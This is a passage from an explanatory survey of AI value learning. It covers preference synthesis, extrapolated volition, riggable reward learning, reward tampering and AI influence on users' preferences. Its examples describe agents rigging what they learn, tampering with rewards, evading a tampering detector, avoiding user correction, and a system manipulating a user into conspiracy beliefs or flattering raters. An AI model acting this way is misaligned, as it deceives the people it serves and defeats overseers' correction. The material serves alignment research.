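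We can also use the standard to judge how much the arbitrary steps matter. Suppose someone is torn about equally between maximising total happiness in the world and maximising average happiness. A powerful AI that weighed these 45 to 55 would create a very different future from one that weighed them 55 to 45. But the person doesn't know her own preferences to within ten percentage points, so Armstrong argues that if one future is acceptable to her, the other should be too. By the same reasoning, the fried cheese does no serious harm, because either lunch is acceptable to her.

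This argument works only if the AI hasn't missed anything important. An AI that recorded her dislike of pain but not her love of company might isolate her from everyone who could hurt her feelings, and no reweighting of the preferences it recorded would prevent that. Armstrong replies that an AI that knows its record of her preferences is incomplete will try to protect anything that might be valuable until it learns more. This safeguard depends on the AI judging its own uncertainty well.

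Adequacy is also judged relative to the person whose preferences are used. Armstrong accepts that the values built from a bigoted or selfish person will be bigoted or selfish. The procedure corrects a cruel man's factual mistakes but not his cruelty, unless he wishes to be less cruel. Acting on the resulting values could therefore be terrible for his neighbours, even if it is adequate for him.

### When the old concepts stop applying

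Even strong and consistent preferences can stop giving clear answers when the concepts in them break down. Armstrong imagines a subspecies bred to want slavery without enjoying it. Most people's objection to slavery combines several ideas, such as coercion, suffering and frustrated wishes, which nearly always occur together. In this case they don't, so the objection no longer gives a clear answer. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he calls this breakdown "model splintering". He calls the task of extending a concept beyond it "concept extrapolation", as physicists did when they extended the concept of energy to relativity.

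One of Armstrong's suggestions uses IRL. An agent that collects diamonds might start out believing something like ancient Greek science, then learn quantum physics, in which nothing corresponds exactly to its old idea of a diamond. He proposes that the agent replay its past behaviour and ask which values, stated in terms of quantum physics, would explain it. If the agent always kept carbon crystals and threw glass away, valuing carbon atoms in a certain arrangement would explain its behaviour well, and it could then pursue that arrangement.

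Replaying the past should at least preserve the agent's behaviour in familiar circumstances, but it cannot settle cases the agent never faced. If the agent never saw a diamond made in a laboratory, its record fits valuing all diamonds and valuing only natural diamonds equally well.

The agent's old mistakes cause more trouble. Suppose it used to think that diamonds were a kind of ice and kept them in a cold cellar. If we explained its behaviour by assuming it had always known modern physics, we would conclude that it valued cold diamonds. To avoid this, we have to include what the agent believed at the time in our explanation. That requires relating the old concepts to the new ones, which is much of the problem that the replay was supposed to solve.

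When past experience doesn't settle a question, Armstrong advises caution. If strange glowing objects start to arrive on the sorting robot's belt, and it isn't sure whether they count as cubes or eggs, its best option may be to press a button that stops more from coming. He applies the same reasoning to people, and would avoid a future in which our moral categories break down because he expects large losses there to be more likely than large gains. He doesn't object to technology transforming the future if those categories still hold.

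### What people would want if they knew more

An older proposal relies much more on change. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggests that a powerful AI should serve what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. In his simplest case, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for B if he knew this, so giving him A doesn't really help him.

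In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve. He says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated volition, because Fred would be horrified by it if he became that person. Armstrong's procedure would also count Fred's hope against his hatred, but it would compare their present strengths, so a weak hope might not outweigh the hatred.

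Yudkowsky describes three things that make an extrapolation of someone's wishes less trustworthy. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when someone could develop in several directions. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when a person will complain whether or not he gets a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. People's extrapolated wishes cohere if many agree strongly and clearly and few strongly disagree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

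The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant descendants will probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky says this may not be a reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but is probably a reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Later in the essay he decides that the starting design should perhaps leave out rules like these, because a need for compromise could make a bad design too hard to replace. The starting design is mainly meant to find out what people would want in its place.

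Armstrong's own procedure can include some extrapolation, by giving weight to futures in which a person changes as she wishes to. But he warns that more extrapolation brings a higher risk of losing important values. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate, and whose improved self wants to be more compassionate still. Each step looks like an improvement to the person taking it, but he eventually values insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally removes the humans because they damage mountains. To prevent this, Armstrong requires each new version to also satisfy the original person's idea of compassion.

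Yudkowsky's proposal has some protection against this. A volition that Fred could not understand would have great distance, and so would justify very little positive action. Yudkowsky also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop it. But a judge who stops whatever looks horrifying may also stop moral progress, since someone in 1800 who saw the year 2000 would have been shocked by much that we now think right.

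### Arbitrary choices and a single scale

Both proposals depend heavily on their designers' choices. Petersen (2020) points out in *Machines learning values* that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard. Armstrong takes his standard from the person's own meta-preferences where she has strong ones, and otherwise from defaults he chose. Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers' choices could make a huge difference, and that different starting designs might settle on different but equally stable answers. He doesn't mind which answer people get as long as it leads to a good place to live. These replies are reasonable if every plausible design gives an acceptable result, but nobody has shown that it does.

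Another objection is to putting all values on a single scale. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley uses impossibility theorems from ethics to argue that an advanced AI should not have a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome one number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that using such functions ignores the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure.

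Armstrong answers that a utility function can be as complicated as we like, and that a person without one can lose out. Someone who prefers cherry pie to chocolate mousse, maple pie to cherry pie and mousse to maple pie could pay for each swap and end up with the dessert she started with. This is a good argument against circular preferences, but incommensurable values need not produce them. A student may be unable to rank a career in medicine against one in music, and still be unable to if doctors earned an extra $100 a year. Giving each career a single number would misrepresent her, because it would mean either that she already prefers one or that the two are exactly equal and the $100 settles the matter.

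### Path dependence and moral growth

The values a person forms depend partly on what she happens to hear first, as with liposuction. Armstrong proposes that the AI predict many futures in which she thinks the question over without undue influence from the AI, and average the weights she ends up giving it. If she is strongly opposed in half of them, with a weight of 0.8, and indifferent in the rest, the AI uses 0.4. But she will live through only one future, and her weight in it will be either 0.8 or 0. If she also wants to agree with the AI, it has a reason to nudge her towards 0.4. Armstrong acknowledges this danger and says he has not yet defined which influences are undue. Yudkowsky would have the AI keep both options open until people decide.

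Armstrong's procedure produces one utility function from a person's preferences at roughly one time. He wants it to be stable so that her values don't drift at random, but stability could also prevent her from growing morally. He replies that some moral growth is factual learning. A woman who wants humanity to flourish, and learns which political system achieves this, can change her politics without changing her basic values. He concedes that this doesn't cover everything people mean by moral growth, and names the possible loss of such growth as one of his two greatest worries about the plan. The other is that people will reject any set of values that a machine presents as theirs, however good it is.

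He also considers averaging a person's preferences over a period. A short period gives too much weight to passing urges, while a long one allows more time for those preferences to drift or be manipulated. An observer choosing how many recent answers to count faces a similar trade-off.

Yudkowsky's design allows for moral growth, since people could replace the whole procedure if their extrapolated wishes agreed on something better. But nothing in the design protects a minority, and he calls it a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to exclude the other 20%. The Last Judge could stop that outcome but not correct it. He still refuses to include a list of rights, because he thinks he would get some of them wrong and that including one would amount to taking over the world.

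### No working version

Neither proposal has a working implementation. Yudkowsky says his essay describes what he wants, not how to build it. Armstrong wrote the preferences and weights in his robot example himself, and assumed that machine learning would sort the important differences from the noise. In the Future of Life Institute interview, the host quotes Armstrong's estimate of a 10% chance that safe AI is possible by this route, and a 95% chance that some of the ideas will help other methods.

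*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* is sympathetic to the aim but invokes the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with a lot of computing power have usually beaten methods that rely on human insight. Armstrong replies that those successes came in tasks where researchers could check the answer, such as winning a game. They cannot check whether an AI has combined someone's preferences correctly, so more data cannot show how far it should simplify them. His reply does not apply to the first half of his plan, which is to find people's mental comparisons. Researchers can test, for example, whether a brain pattern predicts that someone is about to eat, and Armstrong considers finding the comparisons more important than deciding how to add them up.

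## Systems that learn values while acting on them

To find out what someone wants, a system usually has to ask her or watch how she reacts. If it acts on the answers while it is still learning, some answers will let it earn more reward than others. The LessWrong post *Rigged reward learning* gives the example of a household robot with a switch that lets its owner choose between tidying and cooking. If cooking earns more reward, the robot may set the switch itself or manipulate her choice.

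Most of the methods described so far learn a reward function first and pursue it afterwards. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that do both at once. Such systems can look like ordinary Bayesian learners. For example, an AI might start with equal odds that people prefer cake or death and update on what its programmer says. But *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* points out that the AI may be able to influence what the programmer says.

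### Two conditions on a learning process

A history is the sequence of a system's actions and what it observes after each one. Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process ρ as a rule that takes a complete history h and assigns each reward function R a probability, P(R | h, ρ). This definition is deliberately broad, and even covers an AI that writes "death" on the ground and then reads its own writing as evidence of what people want.

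The system looks for the policy π with the highest value:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

Here, the history determines both the reward R(h) that each reward function gives and the weight it gets. A policy can therefore score well either by achieving a lot or by producing a history from which the system learns a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

A learning process is unriggable if the system's policy makes no difference to the reward function it learns on average. Formally,

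$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

is the same for every policy π, and this also holds from any later point in the history. Fair evidence works like this. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of an illness may give a higher or lower figure after a test, but the average over the possible results is still 30%. If the policy does make a difference to the average, the process is riggable.

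Uninfluenceable learning has to meet a stricter condition, that the right reward function depends only on facts about the world. Let μ stand for a possible world, including how the people in it would answer questions. There must be a fixed rule η that gives each reward function a probability in each world, such that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The system's actions can then affect how quickly it finds out which world it is in, but not which reward function is right in that world.

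### Banker or doctor

A child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor. He can ask his mother or his father, and he adopts whatever answer he gets for good. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so he gets 10 if he adopts the banker's reward function and 1 if he adopts the doctor's. Whether his learning is riggable depends on what he believes about his parents:

| What the child believes | Chance his mother says "banker" | Chance his father says "banker" | Verdict |
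|---|---|---|---|
| His parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | ½ | ½ | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | ½ | ½ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| His mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If his parents agree, there is a single fact to discover, and he can learn it from either of them. If he knows that they disagree, he learns nothing by asking. His choice of whom to ask determines his career, and he asks his mother because that gives him 10 rather than 1.

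When the answers are independent, he can't expect to do better by asking one parent than the other, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. Suppose his mother would say "banker" and his father would say "doctor". If he asks his mother, her answer makes him certain that he should be a banker. Her answer is consistent with this world, so the rule η must make banking right in it. If he asks his father instead, the same reasoning shows that η must make medicine right in this world, and no rule can do both.

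Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), compares uninfluenceable learning to a treatment that has no effect on any patient in a medical trial, and unriggable learning to one whose effects average out to zero. Asking the other parent would change the child's career in half of his possible worlds, but as many of these changes lead towards banking as away from it.

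This balance is fragile. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* describes a case in which the child finds a parent's diary before he asks. If the diary raises the chance that his mother will say "banker" to 80% and reveals nothing about his father, the process becomes riggable and he will ask his mother. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the diary would make both equally more likely to say "banker", and he would gain nothing by choosing between them.

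### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can sometimes raise its expected reward by inverting its reward function, even when the learning process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it normally gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to invert the reward so that it gets 1 if the other side wins instead. Whether or not it does so, "white should win" and "black should win" each have a 50% chance of becoming its goal, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent wins 60% of its games when it tries to win and loses 99% when it tries to lose, inverting the reward raises its expected reward from 0.6 to 0.99.

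Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history and the same best policy. The proof may have to add some strange possible worlds. In one example, a ghost has already decided on a child's career and will possess whichever parent the child asks about it. The child's chances of hearing each answer are the same as with independent parents, but the ghost's decision now determines what either parent would say.

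We can add a ghost to the chess game too. Suppose it has decided that white should win, and makes the coin land so that the agent always ends up with that goal. If the agent leaves the reward alone, it plays white. If it inverts the reward, it plays black and loses on purpose. The learning is now uninfluenceable, but the agent still inverts the reward because this is the easiest way to make white win. Losing on purpose is manipulation if the coin determines what the agent should want, but it serves the ghost well if the ghost determines this. The agent's observations and behaviour are the same in both cases, so the designer has to decide which account to use.

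### Accepting a certain loss

Riggable learning can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that his mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor", and that asking his mother lowers his reward by 1 whichever career he ends up in. Asking his mother gives 9 by the banker's reward function and 0 by the doctor's, while asking his father gives 10 and 1. Asking his father is therefore better by both. But the child compares the 9 he would get as a banker with the 1 he would get as a doctor, so he asks his mother.

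Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a sure loss according to every candidate reward function. For any riggable process, they prove that replacing the reward functions with certain others, while keeping the structure of the learning, would make the agent accept such a loss. Not every riggable learner will do so. If medicine were worth 10 and banking 1, for example, the same child would ask his father and lose nothing. A designer who tests a riggable process with one set of rewards therefore can't assume it will behave well with another.

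### What would have been in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues propose a repair that works for any learning process. For example, if we tell an AI to maximise whatever reward function someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now, the AI can write its own. If we instead tell it to maximise the function someone would have written had we never turned it on, writing its own achieves nothing, because what the AI writes is no evidence of what would have been written without it.

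To apply this, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and asks what the original process would have learned if the system had followed it:

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

The result depends on the world and the default policy, but not on what the system actually does, so the learning is uninfluenceable. If the child's default is to ask his mother, the right career is the one she would have named if he had asked.

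Armstrong and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot on a small grid. One step north of its starting square is a pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, and one step south is a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step costs 0.1. Until the robot reaches a parent, it gives each career a probability of one half. They ran the learning algorithm 1,000 times in each setting and compared an ordinary robot with a counterfactual one whose default was to walk to the mother:

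| What the robot expects the parents to say | What the ordinary robot learns to do | Its true reward | Counterfactual robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and does what he says | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same as each other, either equally likely | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 |

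In the first setting, the ordinary robot can predict the mother's answer, but the answer counts only once the robot has heard it, so the robot makes a pointless trip to ask her. In the second, it avoids asking because it would then have to be a doctor. While it stays uncertain, it can count half of the money's value, which leaves 4.9 after the penalty for the step. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and expects a value of 5.2.

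The true rewards in this table are based on the mother's answer, because the researchers used the counterfactual process as their standard. The counterfactual robot was therefore bound to do at least as well as the ordinary robot. If the researchers had chosen the father's answer, the ordinary robot would have earned its full 5.2 in the third setting. The experiment shows how riggable learning goes wrong, but it can't show that a particular default gives the right values.

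### What the conditions leave out

A commenter on Armstrong's post *Learning and manipulating learning* objects that uninfluenceable learning does not prevent manipulation. Suppose an AI is certain from the start that its reward is how much its teacher smiles. Nothing can change this belief, so its learning is uninfluenceable, but it still has a strong reason to give the teacher a drug that makes people smile.

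The problem extends beyond smiles. We could replace the two reward functions of the child whose parents disagree with a single one that gives 10 for asking his mother and 1 for asking his father. If he is certain of this function from the start, his learning is uninfluenceable, yet he still asks his mother. We could rewrite any riggable process this way. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from the combined reward function whether the process behind it was riggable, and say their paper is about flaws in learning, not in rewards or behaviour. A designer therefore can't make a system safe just by moving the part it can influence out of the learning process and into the reward.

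A system can also learn about the wrong fact. In another of the post's examples, an AI can ask two guards whether people prefer cake or death, and one guard always lies. If the AI asks a guard at random and believes him, it is learning properly by Armstrong's definition, although it may kill people who want cake. Finding out which guard is honest first seems more sensible, but that process is riggable, because an AI that expects an inconvenient answer could stop investigating just before it is sure, or force the honest guard to change his answer.

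### Values that form along the way

Uninfluenceable learning requires facts that settle a person's values, or at least how probable different values are, whatever the system does. The most serious objection is that people form some of their values through conversation and experience, including conversations with the system.

Suppose a young woman is undecided between medicine and banking, and would develop a sincere and lasting preference for whichever she tried first. Her assistant can suggest a hospital placement or an internship at a bank. This case has the same structure as the parents who disagree, so an assistant that simply learns from what she says afterwards is riggable. An uninfluenceable assistant has to reach the same view of her values whichever suggestion it makes. If it starts out evenly divided between the two careers, it must still be evenly divided when she is happily in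 her second year of medical school.

Armstrong doubts that anyone has a single true set of values and leaves the designer to supply a rule that connects facts to preferences. But a rule fixed in advance may not allow for values the woman has not yet formed.

One reply is the counterfactual repair, in which the assistant serves the values she would have formed without it. If she would have taken the hospital placement anyway, her love of medicine counts. This lets her values grow through friends, books and luck, and excludes only what the assistant caused. But that includes anything worthwhile she learned from the assistant, such as that she faints at the sight of blood. And the longer she lives with the assistant, the less she will resemble the person she would have been without it.

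The assistant could instead aim at the values she would reach after a fair hearing of both sides, much as Yudkowsky proposes for humanity. How she would respond to such a hearing is a fact about her, so learning it can be uninfluenceable. This works well if every fair hearing would lead her to the same conclusion. If her conclusion would depend on the order of the arguments, the rule can only average the results, as Armstrong suggests for such cases. The assistant is then evenly divided again, even after she has chosen.

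A third possibility is to accept some influence. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it is running will "almost certainly" be riggable, so designers who want strict uninfluenceability must settle a great deal in advance. They suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" and easier to modify, but leave this to future research.

Because of the objection, uninfluenceable learning should not be required of every system that learns values. The conditions are more useful as a warning of where a system's own interests could affect what it learns, though they can't show whether that influence is bad. An assistant may suggest the hospital because the woman likes looking after people, or because doctors are easier to please than bankers. Her expected values move by the same amount in both cases. To tell them apart, a designer needs a view about which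 changes to a person's preferences are legitimate.

### Tampering with the reward

Influencing what a system learns is one form of reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing its task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, including the feedback that trains it, from tampering with the information the function receives. A self-driving car tampers with that information if it exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

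The main example is an agent that should collect diamonds. Its reward function mistakenly favours rocks at first, but the user corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also reach the settings that determine its rewards. A standard agent changes these settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn a reward, then collects both.

One solution is for the agent to judge every plan by its present reward function. It then gains nothing by switching to a function that gives more reward. But if it now values rocks and foresees that the user would correct it to collect diamonds instead, it will avoid the user. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that plans as if its reward function will never change, like the Naive smoker who doesn't foresee his own change of preference. This agent neither seeks nor avoids the correction. It collects rocks until it happens to meet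 the user, then collects diamonds.

Such an agent offers a different answer to the objection about values that form along the way, because it doesn't need the right values to be settled in advance. Once someone updates its reward function, it serves the values the student has as a medical student, and it has no reason to steer her towards either career beforehand. However, it doesn't prepare for a change, so while she still favours banking, it might spend all her savings on a finance course and leave nothing for medical school.

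An uninfluenceable learner does prepare, by visiting the user straight away to find out the right reward function. Everitt and colleagues warn that this incentive to gather information could lead it to interrogate people by force. It may also ignore a genuine correction that it judges uninformative or that the user would not have made under the default policy. When it learns directly about the user's intentions, it depends on the designer's normative assumptions about how the user's words and actions relate to what she wants. To limit the damage from bad assumptions, Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two designs, so that the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if its learning process will never change. It would then have no reason to stop people from replacing that process.

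*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that works with ordinary neural networks. At each step the agent takes one action and asks for approval of another, which it picks independently from the same policy. Suppose the user's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that step. An ordinary agent gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Under the new method, an agent that tampers half the time receives an average of 6 when it asks about working and 5 when it asks about tampering. Tampering raises both averages equally, so the agent learns to work.

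They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, and the agents can push the blocks:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
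| Approval of an independently chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards it cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the detector eventually learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time. Using approval produced most of the improvement. An agent that maximises approval one step at a time has no reason to seek out the blocks, though it may still push them if they are in its way. Asking for approval of an independent action removed most of the remaining tampering. The simulated approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the approval in this test already accounted for the long-term effects of every action.

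The method's guarantee assumes that tampering raises or lowers every score by the same amount. This is plausible for a faulty meter but not for a person. If an assistant persuades its user to enjoy flattery, her approval of flattering answers rises more than her approval of honest ones, and asking her about an independently chosen answer would not correct for the difference. Some assumption about the effects of tampering is unavoidable, however. According to *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, a person's behaviour reveals nothing about her reward function if manipulation can take any form.

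Recent work applies these ideas to language models and the software around them. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that rewrite the code they run on. Later versions inherit the changes, so one act of tampering can persist and compound. A model can also distort its own training data without changing the reward, because people in RLHF compare answers the model wrote. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built a model whose better answers tended to mention "AI". The judge that ranked the answers did not favour the word itself, but training on its rankings raised the share of answers containing it from 19% to 100%.

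## Which preferences to serve when an AI can change them

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. They ask whether the assistant should follow her earlier wishes or her current ones. The assistant may also have helped to change her mind. If it was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries works better than reminding her to eat well. She ends up satisfied, but in a way that would have horrified her at the start. This differs from a riggable learner, which influences what it learns about a person, because the assistant may learn the woman's preferences accurately while changing them.

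### One person, several reward functions

An ordinary MDP has one reward function. Carroll and colleagues propose a dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP), which has a family of them, R_θ, one for each cognitive state θ that the person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything in her that affects how she rates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. The transition chances now cover the person as well as the world:

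$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The AI's action a_t can therefore change both. In practice, R_θ is the reward function that the best available learning method would infer for her in that state. If the method can't separate her preferences from her tiredness, a good night's sleep counts as a change in her reward function.

The main example is a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system either exposes him to conspiracy theories or does nothing. Exposure puts him in an "influenced" state, and doing nothing returns him to his natural one. He rates the system's actions as follows:

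| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each row also covers what Bob wants for times when he is in the other state. Natural Bob does not want to see this material even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and influenced Bob wants to see it even if he stops being one.

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because his two reward functions have opposite optimal policies. The designer therefore needs a further rule that scores whole histories and specifies whose ratings count at each step.

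### What counts as influence

To say that a system influenced Bob, we need to know how he would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues call this his natural reward evolution. It is the distribution of the sequences of cognitive states, written ξ^θ, that he would go through if the system followed the inaction policy π₀ and always did nothing. A policy π influences him if

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_0)$$

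An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

This definition includes side effects. Suppose a system earns reward only for acting unpredictably. If its random recommendations change people's tastes, the objective creates an influence incentive under this definition, even though the change doesn't increase the system's reward. Narrower definitions count only influence that helps the system earn more reward.

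It is often unclear what "doing nothing" means. Studies of social media have compared a platform's algorithm with showing the newest posts first, with random recommendations and with having no platform at all. Each baseline gives a different estimate of how much the algorithm changed people.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, helps to distinguish them. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing to become one, though his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he did become a poet, he would dislike it.

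In the table, R_θ(t) is the rating a person in state θ gives step t, and H is the number of steps. Bob starts in his natural state, and the system plans at least three steps ahead unless the objective is myopic.

| Objective | What the system maximises, on average | Exposes Bob? | Makes Derek a poet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Yes | No |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | Yes | Yes |
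| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | No | Yes |
| Natural-shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_0)\, R_\theta(t)$ | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, without changing the natural reward evolution | No | No |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, one step at a time | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ for a chosen state θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
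| ParetoUD | No single sum (see below) | No | No |

**Real-time reward** scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over many steps come close to this. For Bob, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so constant exposure over H steps scores 100H − 200, while inaction scores 10H. Influencing Bob therefore scores lower than inaction over two steps (0 against 20) but higher over three (100 against 30) or more.

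The ratings don't establish that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, because they come from two reward functions whose units are arbitrary. If we multiply all of natural Bob's ratings by ten, inaction earns 100 a step, as much as influenced Bob gives to exposure, and the first exposure loses 1,000, so influencing Bob never produces a higher total than inaction. Asking Bob for honest ratings doesn't easily solve this, because natural Bob could exaggerate his objection to protect himself, and influenced Bob could exaggerate in return.

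Real-time reward can favour influencing a person even when their natural and influenced selves both prefer inaction. In another example, the natural self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the influenced self rates them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influenced self gives higher ratings to both actions.

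**Final reward** rates everything by the person's last reward function, on the grounds that people judge better with hindsight. Earlier objections don't count, so exposing Bob scores higher, 100 to 10, even if there is only one step. The usual way of training chatbots resembles this objective if we treat each word as a step, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. A chatbot can therefore score higher by flattering them or hiding information.

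**Initial reward** uses the person's first reward function throughout. This is meant to give the system no reason to change the person's preferences, because it will ignore any new ones. Inferring someone's rewards with IRL and then maximising them comes close to this objective if the demonstrations did not change the person. The objective protects natural Bob. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his rewards, the system keeps exposing him, and if he recovers, it converts him back against his present wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system later may not help, since influenced Bob will ask for more of the same.

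Derek's case shows that serving initial preferences can also change them. The ambitious Derek wants to be a poet, so a system that serves that preference makes him a poet, after which he no longer wants to be one. He rates each further step of his new life at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him, and would do so even if he rated each step at −1,000. There is therefore no limit to how unhappy this objective could make him.

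**Natural-shifts reward** rates each step by the reward functions the person would probably have had by then without the system. This allows for growth the person would have achieved alone. But Derek would have stayed ambitious without the system, so a system with this objective still makes him a poet. The objective also gives the system no reason to help people improve on how they would have changed naturally.

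**Constrained real-time reward** avoids influence by definition, since it allows only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only such policy is inaction. For example, a tutor under this rule could not get a bored pupil interested in biology.

With **myopic reward**, the system optimizes only one step ahead, so it can't plan to benefit from changing someone's preferences. It leaves Bob alone if his preferences are still natural, but continues to expose him if he has already been influenced. It also encourages Derek, because the ambitious Derek likes the first step.

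**Privileged reward** uses one reward function that the designer considers correct, whether or not the person ever has it. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition and Evans and colleagues' corrections for bias both fit this description. The objective works well if the designer chooses well, but the formula doesn't help the designer choose between the two Bobs. If the designer chooses the ambitious Derek, the system still makes him a poet, which moves him away from the preferences it is serving.

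**ParetoUD**, the last objective, accepts influence only if every version of the person would. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_0) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of π as rated by someone in state θ. Among these policies, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is best, but both think that either career is better than staying stuck, and so does Taylor now. The system may therefore encourage either.

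ParetoUD doesn't compare one version's numbers with another's, so the arbitrary units don't affect its choices. But it gives each version a veto. Natural Bob rates any exposure below inaction, so the system does nothing, which seems right. The same rule would also deny help to a man with an addiction if his addicted self preferred to be left alone.

These cases and their numbers are invented, and Carroll and colleagues' verdicts on them are their own moral judgements. The cases show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would.

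### Looking further ahead, or less far

Designers can also change the optimisation horizon, which is how many steps ahead a system counts rewards. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under real-time reward, a long enough horizon can make influence optimal. The theorem covers finite, deterministic settings with two reward functions, in which the person changes only if the system takes a particular action and never changes back. Let $\bar r_{\text{after}}$ be the long-run average reward per step that some policy achieves once the person has changed, and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ the best average without any change. If

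$$\bar r_{\text{after}} - \bar r_{\text{without}} > \varepsilon > 0$$

then there is an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. The reason is that influence has a one-off cost, while the gain grows with every step. Bob's case doesn't quite fit the theorem, because he can change back, but the arithmetic is similar. Exposure gains 90 a step over inaction once he has changed, and this would eventually repay any fixed cost.

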